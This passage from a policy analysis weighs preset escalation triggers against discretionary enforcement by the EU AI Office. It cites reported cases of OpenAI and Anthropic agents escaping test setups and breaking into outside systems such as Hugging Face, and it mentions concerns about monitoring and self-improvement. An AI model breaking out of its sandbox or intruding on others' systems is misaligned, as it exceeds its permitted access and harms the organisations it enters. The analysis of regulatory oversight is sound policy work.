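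It would also have been more predictable. On 31 July a Commission official said that the office would "see also if we need to follow up more formally", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Under the table's deadlines, the office would have had to send the questions by that day, and OpenAI would have known that testing had to start within eight weeks.

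### Where the table would go wrong

The table would put Anthropic at Level 4, because its models entered the systems of three organisations, and OpenAI at Level 3. That order is probably wrong. Anthropic's cases came from a misconfigured test and involved fairly simple techniques, whereas ECO reports that more than 700 OpenAI agents worked together against Hugging Face. Anthropic found its cases by searching more than 140,000 runs, a rate of about two breaches per 100,000 runs. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure.

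The table could count a breach one level lower if the company found it through its own search, much as the NRC now ignores White findings that a licensee identifies itself. That would move Anthropic to Level 3, the same as OpenAI. The office would still need to look at the details to see which company had the worse problem.

The indicator would also produce false alarms. If an agent that should have no internet access downloaded a harmless software package, as OpenAI says its agents did from the package registry RubyGems, the agent's company would move to Level 2. That would involve one letter and one reply, which seems acceptable.

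Underreporting is more serious, because a company could stay at Level 1 by not looking for incidents. Other industries have found ways to measure underreporting. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At least ten other sources also contributed reports. The AI Office could compare companies' reports with those from organisations that agents have broken into, such as Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

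A table of preset responses would not settle the dispute over what the Act covers. According to Metz and Stone, the unreleased model did most of the work in the break-in, and Constantin notes that the EU's rules may not cover it. If the research exemption applies to that model, the office could not impose either a preset or a discretionary response on OpenAI for it.

### The case for discretion

Supporters of flexible rules point out that the EU's first draft of the Act aged badly. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, such as screening job applicants, and did not account for a single model with thousands of uses. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned of this gap in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. He praises the final Act for what it "left unfinished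 on purpose", with the Code supplying the detail until harmonised standards exist.

This is a good argument for keeping detail out of legislation, but a weaker one against publishing triggers, because the Commission could put them in guidelines and revise them when they went out of date.

The argument from new risks is stronger. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel's special meeting in October discussed whether people can still monitor models and whether AI systems might improve themselves. An indicator list from 2025 would probably have left out both, so an office that worked only from such a list would have had little reason to ask companies about either.

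Too few companies develop these models for incident statistics to be reliable. Suppose ten equally careful companies each average one break-in a year. If the break-ins follow a Poisson distribution, about 37% of the companies would have none in a given year, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. Two or three of the ten would therefore reach Level 4 in a typical year by chance, while three or four would have clean records. The NRC also works with small counts, but it has decades of data from about 90 reactors to help set its thresholds.

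The small number of companies also supports the advice Chloé Touzet of SaferAI gave in Tech Policy Press to concentrate staff on the leading providers. Officials who know ten companies well can learn more from one conversation than from counting two or three events. The Commission appears to value such conversations too, since the EU AI Act Newsletter summarises its guidance as saying that compliance dialogues will continue and, "if anything, intensify" now that the formal powers apply.

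EU law also requires proportionality. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies the same idea to companies by letting them use less than state-of-the-art methods if those methods "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. A rule that required a recall whenever a model reached a certain score would almost certainly fail in court, because it would ignore the facts of the case. But proportionality is hardly an objection to automatic steps at the lowest level of escalation, such as sending a letter after a certain event, because they place little burden on a company.

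### The case for preset triggers

Few people argue publicly for an EU version of the Action Matrix. Several of them, however, want things that one would provide.

Lawfare argues that waiting for a specific failure "would signal that the office intends to act reactively rather than proactively". The office did roughly this with OpenAI and Anthropic, asking them detailed questions after the break-ins. Preset triggers would also help companies, which could work out the consequences of a bad test result in advance and would have less reason to argue about each letter.

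Arnold and Llerena of LawAI argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. Their point applies to the hypothetical table, which would be useless to the office without a duty to report escapes that harm nobody.

The researchers and civil society groups who wrote to the Commission before its powers began wanted active enforcement. A published table of thresholds would allow this at the lower steps of escalation without a new political decision each time. If President Trump accused Brussels of singling out American companies, the Commission could point to a threshold it had published before it knew who would cross it.

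The American experience weakens this argument. In 2025 and 2026 the NRC made its scheme more lenient after Congress and the White House demanded savings. Political pressure had shifted from individual cases to the table. That is still an improvement in one respect, because a change to a published table is visible and applies to every company, while outsiders cannot see when officials decide not to send a letter.

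Equal treatment may be the best argument for triggers. According to The Decoder, only OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model as of May 2026, although Anthropic had the same duties. In the autumn the AI Office questioned those two companies about specific incidents, but apparently not Google or Meta. The office may have good reasons for the difference, but with a table of triggers it would have had to write them down.

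### Adding indicators without a new law

The Commission already has five instruments that could carry common indicators or preset responses.

| Instrument | What it could add | Whom it would bind | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard request for information (Article 91) | The same figures from every systemic-risk provider each quarter | Every provider that receives it | Each request has to be necessary for assessing compliance |
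| Update of the Code | Common indicators and a fixed format for reports | Companies that sign the new version | Companies can decline to sign |
| Guidelines | Levels, and the office's response to each | In practice, the Commission itself | Courts can disagree with them |
| Delegated act | Benchmarks for entry to the class; extra items in the technical documentation | All providers concerned | Parliament or Council can block it |
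| Harmonised standard | Test methods and ways of calculating indicators | Nobody, but following it earns a presumption of compliance | Slow to write |

A standard request would be the quickest way to collect numbers, and it is close to what Lawfare proposed. The Commission could ask every systemic-risk provider how many test runs it had carried out, how many agents had escaped and how long it took to notice. Quarterly requests might be hard to justify as necessary, but a provider would find it hard to argue that escapes are irrelevant to its duty to assess risk.

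Permanent indicators would fit naturally in the Code, since Article 56 already mentions them. The office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by July 2027. The drafters who rejected KPIs in March 2025 had no enforcement experience, but the next drafters will have a year of incident reports. They would still have to persuade companies to sign, and companies with poor records would have the most reason to refuse.

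Guidelines suit the response side best. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 judgment about competition fines, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. The NRC's rule on deviations is very close to this. The Commission has already clarified expectations in this way by publishing an expert report with a checklist for reading the Code's Commitment 8, though the report contains no triggers.

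The Commission can use delegated acts under Article 51 to change which models are in the systemic-risk class, by adding benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold. The study for the Commission's research centre proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which would fit under this power. Article 53 also lets the Commission amend the list of technical documentation, which it could use to require common figures from every provider, including those that refuse to sign the Code. Neither article lets the Commission decide how the office responds.

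Harmonised standards would give the most reliable measures. A statistical certification method like the one in *Bounding the Black Box* would belong in a standard. So would the shared approach to evaluation that, according to Lawfare, the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea are developing through an international network. But European standards bodies work slowly, and late standards for high-risk AI systems were one reason the Omnibus postponed the rules for those systems.

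Staffing is a smaller obstacle than it seems. In the example of ten companies with an average of one break-in a year each, about six would need testing in a given year. Each test would take six people three months, so the total would be nine person-years, or about a quarter of the annual capacity of the office's 38-person safety unit. The office could do this testing only if it dropped other work or got the extra posts the Commission has requested for 2027.
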